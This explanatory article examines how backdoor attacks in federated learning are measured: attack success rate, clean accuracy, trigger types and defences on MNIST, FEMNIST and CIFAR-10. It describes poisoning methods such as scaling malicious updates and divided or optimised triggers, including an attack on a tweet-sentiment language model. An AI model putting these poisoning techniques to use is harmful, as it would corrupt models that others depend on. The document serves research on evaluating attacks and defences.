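# Measuring backdoor attacks in federated learning: attack success rate, clean accuracy and the MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmarks

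## A federated training run and a backdoor planted in it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, keep to themselves. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for data that is too private or too large to upload, such as the text people type on their phones.

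The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works about as well as before, so researchers describe such an attack with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, called the target label. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Most published figures come from simulations on three collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits), FEMNIST (handwritten digits and letters, grouped by writer) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle).

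### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server draws a random sample of clients and sends each the current global model. Each client trains the model on its own data in small batches, adjusting the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. It may make several passes over its data before it sends the server either the new parameters or their difference from the old ones. The server averages what it receives and uses the average to form the global model for the next round.

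McMahan and colleagues fixed the sample at a tenth of the clients for most of their experiments, because larger samples brought diminishing returns. In their CIFAR-10 test, with 100 clients holding 500 training images each, the global model reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds.

Averaging the parameters of separate neural networks does not necessarily give a usable network. When the same researchers averaged two MNIST models that had started from different random parameters, the result was poor. They got a better result with two models that started from the same parameters and then trained on different data; the average fitted the full training set better than either model did. Federated learning resembles this second experiment because every client in a round starts from the same global model.

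The averaging rule, FedAvg, comes in two forms. The original form weights each client by the amount of data it holds. In the notation of Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, with a round number added, it reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, $S$ is the set of clients in the round, $w_i$ is the model that client $i$ returns, $n_i$ is the number of training examples on that client, and $n_S$ is the total over all clients in the round. The other form, which goes back to Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, counts every client equally:

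$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i \in S} (w_i - w_t)$$

Here $m$ is the number of clients in the round, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves towards the average. If all clients hold the same amount of data and $\eta$ is 1, the two formulas give the same result.

Equal weighting and weighting by data size give different averages when clients hold different amounts of data. If one of ten clients in a round is malicious and the nine honest ones hold 500 images each, equal weighting gives the attacker 10% of the average, however many images it holds. Weighting by data size gives it about 18% if it holds 1,000 images and about 2% if it holds 100. A client can also lie about its data size to gain influence, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues,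 2025) uses equal weights for that reason. It also reports that the literature is divided. For example, Wang and colleagues weight by data size, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues weight equally. A difference in ASR between two such papers may therefore come partly from the averaging method rather than the attacks.

Papers that weight clients equally can still divide the summed updates by different numbers, so their values of $\eta$ can't be compared on their own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1 in their CIFAR-10 experiment but divide by all 100 clients instead of the ten in the round, so the global model moves only a tenth of the way to the average. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divides by ten and sets $\eta$ to 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which gives the same step despite the tenfold difference in $\eta$.

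Neither form protects against a malicious client, and papers use FedAvg as the undefended baseline. FedAvg is also the rule most readily available to practitioners. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compared fourteen federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. All fourteen offer FedAvg, and only three list an averaging rule designed to resist malicious updates.

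### What the attacker wants, and what it can alter

In an untargeted attack, which many papers call Byzantine, the attacker sends updates that make the global model less accurate on all inputs, so clean accuracy is enough to measure the damage. A successful backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, and only a test with the trigger reveals it. ASR alone is not enough to measure a backdoor either, because a model that labeled every image "bird" would have an ASR of 100% for the target label "bird".

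Backdoors in centrally trained models were already known when Bagdasaryan and colleagues started research on backdoors in federated learning, and the practice of reporting ASR and clean accuracy together, with a paper circulated in 2018 and published at a conference in 2020. Their attacker wanted high accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor task, and wanted the backdoor to last for many rounds after the attack. In one experiment, they taught a CIFAR-10 classifier to label green cars as birds. A single malicious client in a single round raised ASR, which they called "backdoor accuracy", to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded over the following rounds. A backdoor triggered by cars in front of a striped wall faded more slowly. The researchers guessed that green cars look more like the honest clients' images, so honest training overwrites that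 backdoor sooner.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples on its own client and runs the prescribed training on them. Some papers call this a black-box attack, because the attacker needs no control over the training software. In model poisoning, or a white-box attack, the attacker also changes the training procedure or edits the update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used model poisoning. Besides mislabeling pictures, they multiplied the malicious update by 100, which cancelled the dilution from averaging and practically replaced the global model.

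On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and scaled their updates did as well as a data-poisoning attacker who controlled 20%. Data poisoning in a single round failed, which is unsurprising because an unscaled update enters the global model at one hundredth of its size. Wang and colleagues later got data poisoning to work by using rare natural images and an attacker that took part every ten rounds. The earlier failure came from tests of particular triggers and schedules, so it does not show that data poisoning is harmless in general.

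The two categories are not always distinct in practice, because an attacker who sends unscaled updates may still train differently from honest clients. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), malicious clients do not scale their updates, but they make six passes over their data in each round, while honest clients make two.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a small patch in one corner. The attacker stamps it on some training images and, later, on any image they want the model to misclassify. Xie and colleagues divided such a pattern among several attackers, who each trained with one piece, and then tested the global model with the whole pattern. They reported that this produced a stronger and longer-lasting backdoor than a single attacker training with the complete pattern. Lian and colleagues attributed most of that advantage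 to the comparison having used four attackers against one.

An edge-case trigger is a rare kind of natural input, so the attacker does not need to add a pattern. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term, collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, and labelled them "truck". The green cars were a similar, earlier trigger, though CIFAR-10 contains some green cars. Finally, the attacker can optimise an added pattern during training. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) adapts the pattern to the way the global model changes over the rounds. Earlier attacks had fixed the pattern in advance or tuned it only to the attacker's local data and model.

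An ASR of 80% means that the attacker can redirect most images of any kind if the trigger is a patch, but only that the model misclassifies most pictures of one airline's planes if the trigger is an edge case. The edge-case ASR doesn't measure how the model classifies other planes.

All of this assumes a single global model, but some federated systems give each client a personalised model that differs wholly or partly from every other client's. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes methods in which clients exchange a complete model from methods in which each client keeps some layers, such as the final classifier, to itself.

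### One experiment from start to finish

Researchers run published attacks almost entirely in simulation, with one program acting as the server and all the clients. Dao and colleagues, who built a software suite for testing attacks and defences under common settings, ran a typical experiment on CIFAR-10. It had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server drew ten clients from the 100 each round.

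The experimenter first divides the 50,000 training images among the clients. Dao and colleagues do this unevenly, so one client may hold many images of trucks and hardly any of frogs. They set the Dirichlet parameter, alpha, to 0.5; smaller values make the split more uneven. The experimenter also chooses the neural network (here ResNet-18, a common image classifier), the learning rates, the batch size and the number of passes honest clients make over their data in each round.

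The experimenter must also choose the attacker's settings, including the target label, the size and position of the patch, the number of passes that malicious clients make, and whether they scale their updates. For their fixed-pattern attack, Dao and colleagues stamp a patch of five by five pixels on 20 of the 64 images in each malicious training batch. It also matters whether the program adds the patch before or after it rescales the pixel values for the network. A less obvious choice is whether the malicious clients all hold the same data. They did in several earlier studies, but Dao and colleagues give each malicious client its own data, and they found that this choice greatly affects attacks that manipulate updates.

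Dao and colleagues first train the global model with honest clients only, until its accuracy levels off. Malicious clients then send poisoned updates during an attack window of 300 rounds. The server still draws ten clients at random each round. On average one of them is malicious, but about a third of the rounds have no attacker and about a quarter have two or more. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, put every attacker into every round in their test of repeated attacks. After the window closes, Dao and colleagues run another 300 honest rounds to see how long the backdoor survives.

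The experimenter measures clean accuracy by running the global model on the unmodified test images, and ASR by running it again with the patch added. The experimenter also has to decide which test images to count, which round to report, how many times to repeat the run with different random draws, and whether the server uses a defence.

Four experiments show how far these choices diverge, even though all of them use CIFAR-10 and average ten clients per round.

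| Experiment | Network | Clients | Averaging | Alpha | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 100 | Equal weights | 0.9 | One client in one round, or a varying share of all clients |
| Wang and colleagues | VGG-9 | 200 | By data size | 0.5 | Usually one client every tenth round |
| Dao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 100 | Equal weights | 0.5 | Ten clients, drawn at random over 300 rounds |
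| Lian and colleagues (main setting) | ResNet-18 or VGG-11 | 100 | Equal weights | 0.5 | One or four clients, drawn at random over 200 rounds |

Small settings can matter as much as the ones in the table. Lian and colleagues compared attacks in pairs of runs with the same clients, data and random draws. On small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set with pictures of clothing), the divided trigger trailed the complete one by up to 56.1 percentage points when malicious clients made two passes over their data. With six passes, the best number for both attacks, the divided trigger did slightly better. On CIFAR-10, moving the four pieces of the trigger from a tight cluster to the corners of the image raised the divided attack's ASR by 28.5 points, measured 100 rounds after the attack ended.

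Papers often omit such settings. Lian and colleagues checked fifteen peer-reviewed papers that use the divided-trigger attack as a baseline, and four do not give the number of clients that carry it out.

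## Attack success rate: which test images are counted

Attack success rate is a fraction, and papers differ in which test images they use to calculate it. In the usual version, the experimenter sets aside the test images that already belong to the target class, adds the trigger to all the others, and finds the share that the model assigns to the target label:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{\,i : y_i \neq \tau \ \text{and}\ f(T(x_i)) = \tau\,\}}{\#\{\,i : y_i \neq \tau\,\}}$$

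Here $x_i$ is a test image, $y_i$ is its true label, $T(x_i)$ is the same image with the trigger, $f(T(x_i))$ is the class the model predicts for it, $\tau$ is the target label, and # stands for "the number of". The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, so the denominator is 9,000 once the target class is left out. If the target label is "bird" and the model labels 7,200 of the 9,000 triggered images "bird", the ASR is 80%.

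Only predictions of the target label count as successes. If the target is "bird" and the model labels a frog image with the trigger "deer", the attack fails on that image, even if the trigger caused the error. ASR also counts images that the model would have labelled "bird" without the trigger, because even a model that ignores the trigger mislabels some images as the target. If such a model has clean accuracy $a$ and its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, its ASR is $(1-a)/9$. Dao and colleagues began their CIFAR-10 attacks from a model with a clean accuracy of 74%, which gives about 2.9%.

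The test images should also be new to the model. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) attacked a model that recognises ten kinds of doodle. They point out that 403 of their 500 test drawings of circles were also among the model's original training images, which may make it harder to get the model to misclassify those drawings. Testing a backdoor on the same data used to train it would instead tend to raise the ASR. According to Dao and colleagues, this is how Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last longer, was tested.

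### Images that already belong to the target class

Suppose that the experimenter leaves the birds in. The model labels most of them "bird" with or without a trigger, and each one counts as a success. If a share $\pi$ of the test images belongs to the target class, and the model assigns a share $h$ of those to the target label when they carry the trigger, the reported rate is

$$R = \pi h + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{ASR}$$

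With ten equally common classes and $h$ close to 1, this is about $0.1 + 0.9 \times \mathrm{ASR}$. A true ASR of 50% is reported as 55%, and a true ASR of 90% as 91%. To undo the inflation, a reader can subtract 0.1 from the reported rate and divide the result by 0.9.

A model with no backdoor scores about 10% by this measure, even if it is not very accurate. The trigger does not change its predictions, and about a tenth of them are "bird" as long as the model does not favour any class. This baseline depends on the number of classes. If the classes were equally common, it would be about 1.6% for FEMNIST, which has 62 classes, and 50% for a two-class task such as labelling tweets positive or negative.

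The inflation is largest where the true ASR is low, so it matters most in papers on defences. If target-class images are counted, a defence that reduces the ASR to 2% on CIFAR-10 will appear to reduce it only to 11.8%. Readers can also use this as a rough check on papers that don't define their test set. An ASR of 1% or 2% on ten balanced classes was almost certainly measured without target-class images, unless the defence damaged the model so much that it rarely predicts the target label.

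Some papers state explicitly that they exclude images from the target class. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, put the trigger on half of the test set and did not count these images. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, also exclude them and explain that counting them would inflate the attack's success.

*A3FL* doesn't specify whether its attack success rate (ASR) counts test images that already belong to the target class, "bird". It puts the trigger on "each input in the testing set" and reports the fraction that the model "misclassified" as the target class. A bird labelled "bird" is not misclassified, so the wording suggests that birds can't count as successes. But if they stayed in the denominator, the ASR on CIFAR-10 could never exceed 90%, and the paper reports 99.75% for one malicious client against a server that limits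 the size of updates. Birds must therefore be included in both the numerator and the denominator or excluded from both.

Whether birds are counted makes a negligible difference to A3FL's score, but it matters more for the other attacks, the best of which scored 13.9% in the same test. If that figure includes birds, the ASR without them was about 4.3%, and A3FL's ASR was about 23 times as high, rather than seven times.

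The ambiguity persists in newer work. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) also describes ASR as the fraction of triggered inputs "misclassified as the target label". The formula in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues divides by the number of "targeted samples" without specifying whether these can include images of the target class.

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) uses a separate trigger for every class. It describes putting each trigger on all test samples, and it averages the success rates over the triggers. A harmless model with ten classes therefore still scores exactly 10%, however common each class is, because it gives each image the same label whichever trigger is added, so each image counts as a success for exactly one of the ten triggers.

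### All classes or one source class

The formula above describes an all-to-one attack, in which the trigger should turn an image of any class into the target. In a one-to-one attack, the trigger only needs to work on images from one source class, so the experimenter tests only those images. The condition $y_i \neq \tau$ in the formula becomes $y_i = s$, where $s$ is the source class. Dao and colleagues note that the Neurotoxin paper tested a one-to-one attack, with class 5 as the source and class 2 as the target, while most other studies use all-to-one attacks.

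The two kinds of ASR are not comparable. If a trigger makes the model classify every dog in the CIFAR-10 test set as a bird but has no effect on other classes, its one-to-one ASR is 100% and its all-to-one ASR is about 11%, because dogs make up 1,000 of the 9,000 non-bird images. An all-to-one ASR of 50% can come from a trigger that works on half the images of every class, or from one that works perfectly on some classes and hardly at all on others. Only a separate ASR for each class would distinguish these cases.

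Perifanis and Pavlidis use the name ASR for both kinds of test. In their backdoor experiment, malicious clients add a small white pattern to some of their drawings and relabel them "donut". The ASR is the share of 4,500 test drawings of other things that the model labels "donut" when the pattern is added. In their label-flipping experiment, malicious clients relabel their circles "donut" without adding a pattern. The ASR is the share of the 500 unaltered test circles that the model labels "donut". One drawing changes the ASR by 0.022 percentage points in the backdoor test and by 0.2 points in the label-flipping test.

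### Edge-case triggers and small test sets

Edge-case attacks add no pattern to images, so the experimenter can't make test images from the standard test set and needs a separate collection. Qin and colleagues measured edge-case ASR on 100 images for FEMNIST and 196 for CIFAR-10, using material from Wang and colleagues. The FEMNIST images are handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records, which the attacker wants the model to classify as 1s. The CIFAR-10 images are the Southwest Airlines planes, and the target label is "truck".

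Since no plane is a truck, the target-class problem doesn't arise. The small number of images is a problem, though. If the test images are a random sample of those the attacker might use, the 95% margin of error for an ASR of $p$ measured on $n$ images is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest at 50%, where it takes the following values.

| Test | Images | Margin at an ASR of 50% |
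|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all classes except the target | 9,000 | ±1.0 points |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, backdoor | 4,500 | ±1.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, one source class | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, label flipping | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| Qin and colleagues, edge-case planes | 196 | ±7.0 points |
| Qin and colleagues, edge-case 7s | 100 | ±9.8 points |

The ±7-point margin for the planes is too narrow, because the 196 test images come from only 49 photographs. Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs from Google Images, kept 49 for testing, and added copies of those 49 rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the model always gave the same answer for all four versions of a photograph, the test would contain only 49 independent results and the margin would be ±14 points. The real margin is between 7 and 14 points, assuming that a Google search gives a random sample of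 Southwest planes.

Qin and colleagues average three runs with different random seeds. This reduces the variation from training but not the error from having so few photographs, because every run uses the same ones. Averaging over rounds has the same limitation.

The edge-case results of Dao and colleagues seem to come from test sets of the same sizes. On FEMNIST, the highest ASRs they report for single rounds are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 images. On CIFAR-10, the highest ASRs all correspond to a whole number of images out of 196. The peak there was 50.5% with plain FedAvg and 51.5% with a defence that limits the size of updates, a difference of two images.

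When two attacks are tested on the same images, the margin for the difference between them is usually smaller than it appears from the table, because an image that is easy for one attack tends to be easy for the other. The margin depends on how many images the results differ on. If two models gave different results on 20 of the 196 planes, the margin for the difference would be about 4.5 points, before any allowance for the rotated copies. Papers rarely include the image-by-image results needed to work this out.

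### Triggers that attackers train in pieces

Researchers normally measure the ASR of the divided-trigger attack of Xie and colleagues with the whole pattern, not the separate pieces. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, say they test it with the assembled trigger. Nguyen and colleagues describe a later variant in which each malicious client optimises its own piece, and the attacker also combines the pieces at test time.

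No client has trained on the complete pattern, so the test measures whether the global model responds to a combination that was absent from training. A test with a single piece would instead measure how well the model learned one attacker's piece. The whole pattern can work much better than any single piece, so an ASR is hard to interpret without a description of the test pattern.

The size of the assembled trigger also matters. If each of four attackers has a piece as large as the complete trigger in the attack used for comparison, the assembled trigger alters four times as many pixels, and a higher ASR may be due only to its being more conspicuous. Dao and colleagues avoid this by giving the assembled trigger the same number of pixels as the triggers in the other attacks.

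### What a clean model scores

An ASR is evidence of a backdoor only if a model without a backdoor would score lower. Such a model usually scores close to zero when the pattern is fixed. Perifanis and Pavlidis checked this by running each experiment without any malicious clients. The clean model labelled 19 of the 4,500 drawings with the pattern (0.42%) as "donut", and 3 of the 500 unaltered circles (0.60%).

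These small numbers helped to interpret the weakest attacks. When half the clients relabelled their circles, only about a fifth of the total, the ASR was again 0.60%, so the attack had no measurable effect. With one malicious client out of ten, the backdoor's ASR was 0.73%, which is 14 drawings more than in the clean run and could be chance. With three malicious clients it was 21.87%, which is high enough that the clean result hardly affects the interpretation.

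A malicious client can optimise its trigger by using the global model it receives to find a pattern that already pushes images towards the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) can then be high before any poisoning. Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 with such triggers after 2,000 honest rounds and no poisoning.

Some common thresholds are no higher than that. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023), a defence paper, counts an attack as successful if the ASR exceeds 60%. An optimised trigger could bring the ASR close to 60% on a model that nobody has attacked.

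Measurements of a backdoor's lifespan are even easier to distort. Researchers commonly count the rounds after the attack for which the ASR stays above 50%. If the trigger scores 60% on a clean model, the ASR could stay above 50% indefinitely, even after honest training had erased the backdoor. The trigger might also lose its effect as the model changes. A long lifespan for an optimised trigger is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter tests the same trigger on a model that went through the same rounds without an attack.

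### Backdoor or adversarial perturbation

Dao and colleagues describe these optimised triggers as universal adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, calculated to make an existing model misclassify it. It is universal if the same change works on many inputs. It exploits a weakness that arises in ordinary training, whereas a backdoor is added to the model's parameters by the attacker.

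An attack may combine an adversarial perturbation with poisoned updates. *A3FL*, for example, optimises the trigger to fool the current global model, which alone would produce an adversarial perturbation. It also optimises the trigger to fool a second copy of the model, which the attacker has trained to ignore the trigger. The malicious client also trains on images with the trigger, so the final ASR combines the effects of the trigger pattern and the poisoned updates without separating them.

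The results for one defence suggest that the balance varies widely between attacks. Dao and colleagues tested BackdoorIndicator, which tries to detect malicious updates and remove them before averaging. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these results:

| Attack | Malicious updates detected | ASR, average of last 30 attack rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Divided trigger | 100.0% | 2.1% |
| A3FL | 93.5% | 17.2% |
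| IBA | 99.3% | 100.0% |

IBA is an attack that trains a neural network to generate the trigger. In this set-up, about 300 malicious updates reach the server over the attack window, so a detection rate of 99.3% means that only about two got past the detector, yet the ASR was 100%. Dao and colleagues count this as a failure of the defence. More likely, the detector worked and IBA barely needed the poisoned updates, because its generator had learned to make triggers that fool the model even without a backdoor. The two remaining updates may still have been enough to plant a backdoor. A run in which IBA's clients generate triggers but send honest updates would show which explanation is right.

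A3FL's ASR, by contrast, fell to 17.2% with most of its updates removed, so the pattern alone probably fooled the model on no more than about a sixth of the images. On FEMNIST, when the server used Krum, a rule that keeps the single update most similar to the others, A3FL's ASR was only 3.4%, while IBA's was again 100%. Subtracting 60 points from every result for an optimised trigger would therefore be wrong. The clean-model score depends on the attack, the dataset and the model, so it has to come from the same experiment.

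The plain ASR is fine for measuring what an attacker can achieve at test time, and for that purpose the distinction arguably doesn't matter. The model's users suffer the same misclassification either way, and an attacker with a reliable trigger has no reason to care why it works.

But most papers in this field use ASR to answer other questions, such as how many malicious clients an attack needs or whether a defence removes their influence. An adversarial perturbation needs no malicious updates. A client could follow the training rules, use the model it receives to compute a trigger, and never send the server anything suspicious. Filtering or averaging updates can't be expected to stop this, so it is a mistake to count it as a failure of the defence. The remedy would be to make the model itself less sensitive to such patterns, which Dao and colleagues also recommend as a direction for research.

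There is a theoretical link between the two phenomena. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a network with adversarial examples can also be given a backdoor by a limited change to its parameters. For a fully connected network, the change needed in layer $l$ satisfies

$$\lVert W_l - W_l' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

where $W_l$ and $W_l'$ are the layer's weights before and after, $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of the adversarial perturbations, $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of backdoor examples, and $\rho_l$ is a measure of how distinct the training and backdoor examples are from one another inside the network (the smallest singular value of the matrix of their activations). The idea of the proof is to choose new weights that treat an unaltered backdoor example as the old weights treated its perturbed version, while leaving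 the layer's output for ordinary examples as it was. The more easily small perturbations fool a network, the smaller the change that plants a backdoor.

The proof requires the examples' activations to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many units as there are examples, a demanding condition for a dataset of 50,000 images. The theorem also addresses only whether a backdoor exists, not whether an attacker could produce it through federated averaging. It therefore explains why a model vulnerable to one kind of attack may also be vulnerable to the other, but it does not help distinguish the two attacks in a test result.

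This requires a clean model for comparison. The model from just before the attack is the easiest choice, and is enough to reveal a problem like the 60% result. A better choice is the model from a second run with the same data and random draws, in which the malicious clients behave honestly. It has trained for the same number of rounds as the attacked model, so differences between the two are less likely to come from ordinary training.

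The experimenter also has to choose which trigger to test on the clean model. The fairer test is to optimise a new trigger for the clean model, with the same amount of computation, and measure how high the ASR goes without poisoning. Reusing the trigger from the attacked run is simpler, but that trigger was tuned to a different model and may fail on the clean one for that reason alone, which would exaggerate the backdoor's importance. If the trigger is a fixed pattern, the two tests are identical.

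The difference between the attacked and clean models' ASRs is the number of percentage points that poisoning added. Poisoning adds 40 points if the ASR rises from 60% to 100%, or if a fixed pattern's ASR rises from 1% to 41%. In the first case, poisoning made the attack succeed on every image where the pattern had not already fooled the clean model, and in the second on only about 40% of them. It is therefore best to report both ASRs along with the difference. The comparison still can't show whether the attacked model has also learned a backdoor response to the images where the pattern already fooled the clean model.

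## Clean accuracy and its trade-off with attack success

ASR covers only inputs with the trigger. Clean accuracy covers the ordinary ones, and in the same notation it is

$$a = \frac{\#\{\,i : f(x_i) = y_i\,\}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of test inputs. Images of the target class count like any others. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the 95% margin of error at an accuracy of 75% is less than one percentage point.

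An accuracy of 75% means little without a baseline, and the right baseline depends on the question. To find out whether an attack is noticeable, the experimenter compares the attacked model with one from an identical run without the attack. To find out what a defence costs, the experimenter compares a defended model with an undefended one and leaves the attack out of both runs, because the server pays that cost whether or not anyone attacks. When a paper tests a defence under attack, the two effects are mixed, and it takes three accuracies to separate them:

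$$a_0 - a_{DA} = (a_0 - a_D) + (a_D - a_{DA})$$

where $a_0$ is the accuracy with neither defence nor attack, $a_D$ is the accuracy with the defence alone, and $a_{DA}$ is the accuracy with both. If these are 80%, 74% and 73%, the defence accounts for six of the seven lost points and the attack for one. A paper that gives only the 80% and the 73% leaves open which of them did the damage.

### Accuracy lost to the attack

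Backdoors planted by data poisoning alone often barely reduce clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues plotted accuracy over the whole run for four kinds of trigger, and the curves nearly match that of a run without an attack. One trigger, a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image, reached an ASR of 97.5% on a ResNet-18 that still classified 78.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The single malicious client had put the trigger on half of its own images, about 0.55% of all the training data, so the model had plenty of clean examples to learn from.

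There is more disagreement about whether scaled updates reduce accuracy on the main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported that their scaled attack did not. Chen and colleagues found that scaling can reduce it significantly, and they argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should never scale. The disagreement could be partly due to when experimenters measure accuracy. Dao and colleagues used scaled updates against a language model that labels tweets positive or negative. Its accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began, then gradually recovered while the attack continued, so results from the last round alone would not show the drop.

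Chen and colleagues therefore average over the last tenth of the training rounds. For untargeted attacks, they define the loss of utility as

$$\mathrm{BDA} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L} (a_t - \hat{a}_t)$$

where $L$ is the set of rounds in the last tenth, $a_t$ is the accuracy of the normally trained model in round $t$, and $\hat{a}_t$ is the accuracy of the poisoned one. (BDA stands for "byzantine degradation accuracy".) For backdoors they report the poisoned model's average accuracy over the same rounds, without subtracting a baseline, along with a measure of how much it fluctuates. A reader who wants to know what a backdoor cost has to look up the accuracy of the unattacked model and do the subtraction.

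The averages distinguish attacks that would rank together on ASR alone. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, the divided-trigger attack reached a high ASR at one of the proportions of malicious clients that Chen and colleagues tested, but clean accuracy collapsed. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the edge-case attack kept a high ASR with a comparatively small loss of clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider the edge-case result more worrying because the operator of a real system would notice a collapse in accuracy.

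Smaller losses in clean accuracy are harder to notice than such comparisons suggest, because an operator has no unattacked run to compare against. A sudden fall would stand out, but the operator could not tell that the model is two points worse than it would otherwise have been. The server may not even have ordinary test data of its own. Dao and colleagues assume it has none, because collecting such data would conflict with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

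### Collapsed models

Suppose training fails and a CIFAR-10 model labels every image "frog". Its clean accuracy is 10%. Its ASR is 100% if the target label is "frog" and 0% if the target label is "bird", although the trigger has no effect in either case. Without the clean accuracy, a reader would mistake the 100% for a perfect attack and the 0% for a perfect defence. If the label that the model gives every image changes from round to round, the average ASR over rounds can fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

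Something like this may have happened in one of Dao and colleagues' tests of Robust Learning Rate (RLR), a defence that reverses the server's update to a parameter when too few clients agree on the update's direction. Against the fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR averaged only 11.3% over the last 30 attack rounds. Yet with RLR the ASR reached 100% in at least one round for each of the five attacks they tried, including the divided trigger, whose ASR never exceeded 46.1% against plain FedAvg.

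The edge-case result is even odder. The ASR averaged 2.8% at the end of the attack, but Dao and colleagues report a backdoor lifespan of 133 rounds, so the ASR must have risen above 50% afterwards, even though a backdoor should not get stronger once the poisoning ends. A model that predicts mostly one label and later mostly another would produce all of these numbers. The clean accuracy in the same rounds would show whether this happened, but the paper's accuracy figures come from separate runs without an attack, in which RLR reached only 27.9%.

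Dao and colleagues nevertheless name RLR as one of two defences that can partially mitigate the strongest attacks, and they say it completely stopped A3FL on FEMNIST, where the ASR was 0.2%. Judging that claim requires the FEMNIST model's accuracy, because an ASR of 0.2% could equally come from a model that works or one that always gives the wrong letter.

### Accuracy lost to the defence

Qin and colleagues tested four common defences against the Hello Kitty trigger, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The server drew ten clients per round, and the malicious client took part in every tenth round.

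The simplest defence was norm clipping, which shortens any update $\Delta_i$ whose length exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

Clipping with a threshold of $c = 1$, a value from earlier work, did not help. Lowering the threshold to $c = 0.5$ reduced the ASR, but clean accuracy also fell significantly. This is probably because a client who only poisons data sends an update of about the same length as an honest one, so a threshold low enough to shorten the attacker's update also shortens honest updates. When the server added more random noise to the updates, both the ASR and clean accuracy fell.

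Krum lowered the ASR but also greatly reduced accuracy, which is unsurprising because it keeps one client's update and discards the other nine. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the most similar updates (seven in this test), preserved more accuracy but failed to stop the attack. It discarded three updates per round and there was never more than one malicious client, so the malicious update must often have been more typical than three of the honest ones.

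Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch under each defence, with no attacker present, to measure separately how much the defence lowers clean accuracy. The table also gives the ASR of their fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 attack rounds.

| Rule | What the server does | Accuracy without an attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Averages all updates | 74.8% | 58.2% |
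| Norm clipping | Shortens long updates, then averages | 73.3% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extreme values for each parameter, then averages | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| RFA | Takes a geometric median of the updates | 68.9% | 81.0% |
| Krum | Keeps the update most similar to the others | 68.2% | 5.1% |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter | 54.1% | 59.5% |
| RLR | Reverses the step where too few clients agree | 27.9% | 11.3% |
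| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to clients with similar updates | 10.2% | 86.5% |

The numbers in the accuracy table almost certainly come from CIFAR-10, although the caption does not name a dataset and the table appears under an appendix heading about FEMNIST. FedAvg's 74.8% is close to the 74.0% that Dao and colleagues give for their CIFAR-10 model before the attack. FoolsGold's 10.2% is about what guessing would score on ten equally common classes, while guessing among FEMNIST's 62 classes would score far less.

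The model trained with FoolsGold learned nothing. FoolsGold relies on the assumption that malicious clients send similar updates and honest clients do not, and here it apparently penalised honest clients whose updates were similar. RLR may have had the opposite problem, since clients with very different data often send conflicting updates for a parameter, and the rule then moves it the wrong way.

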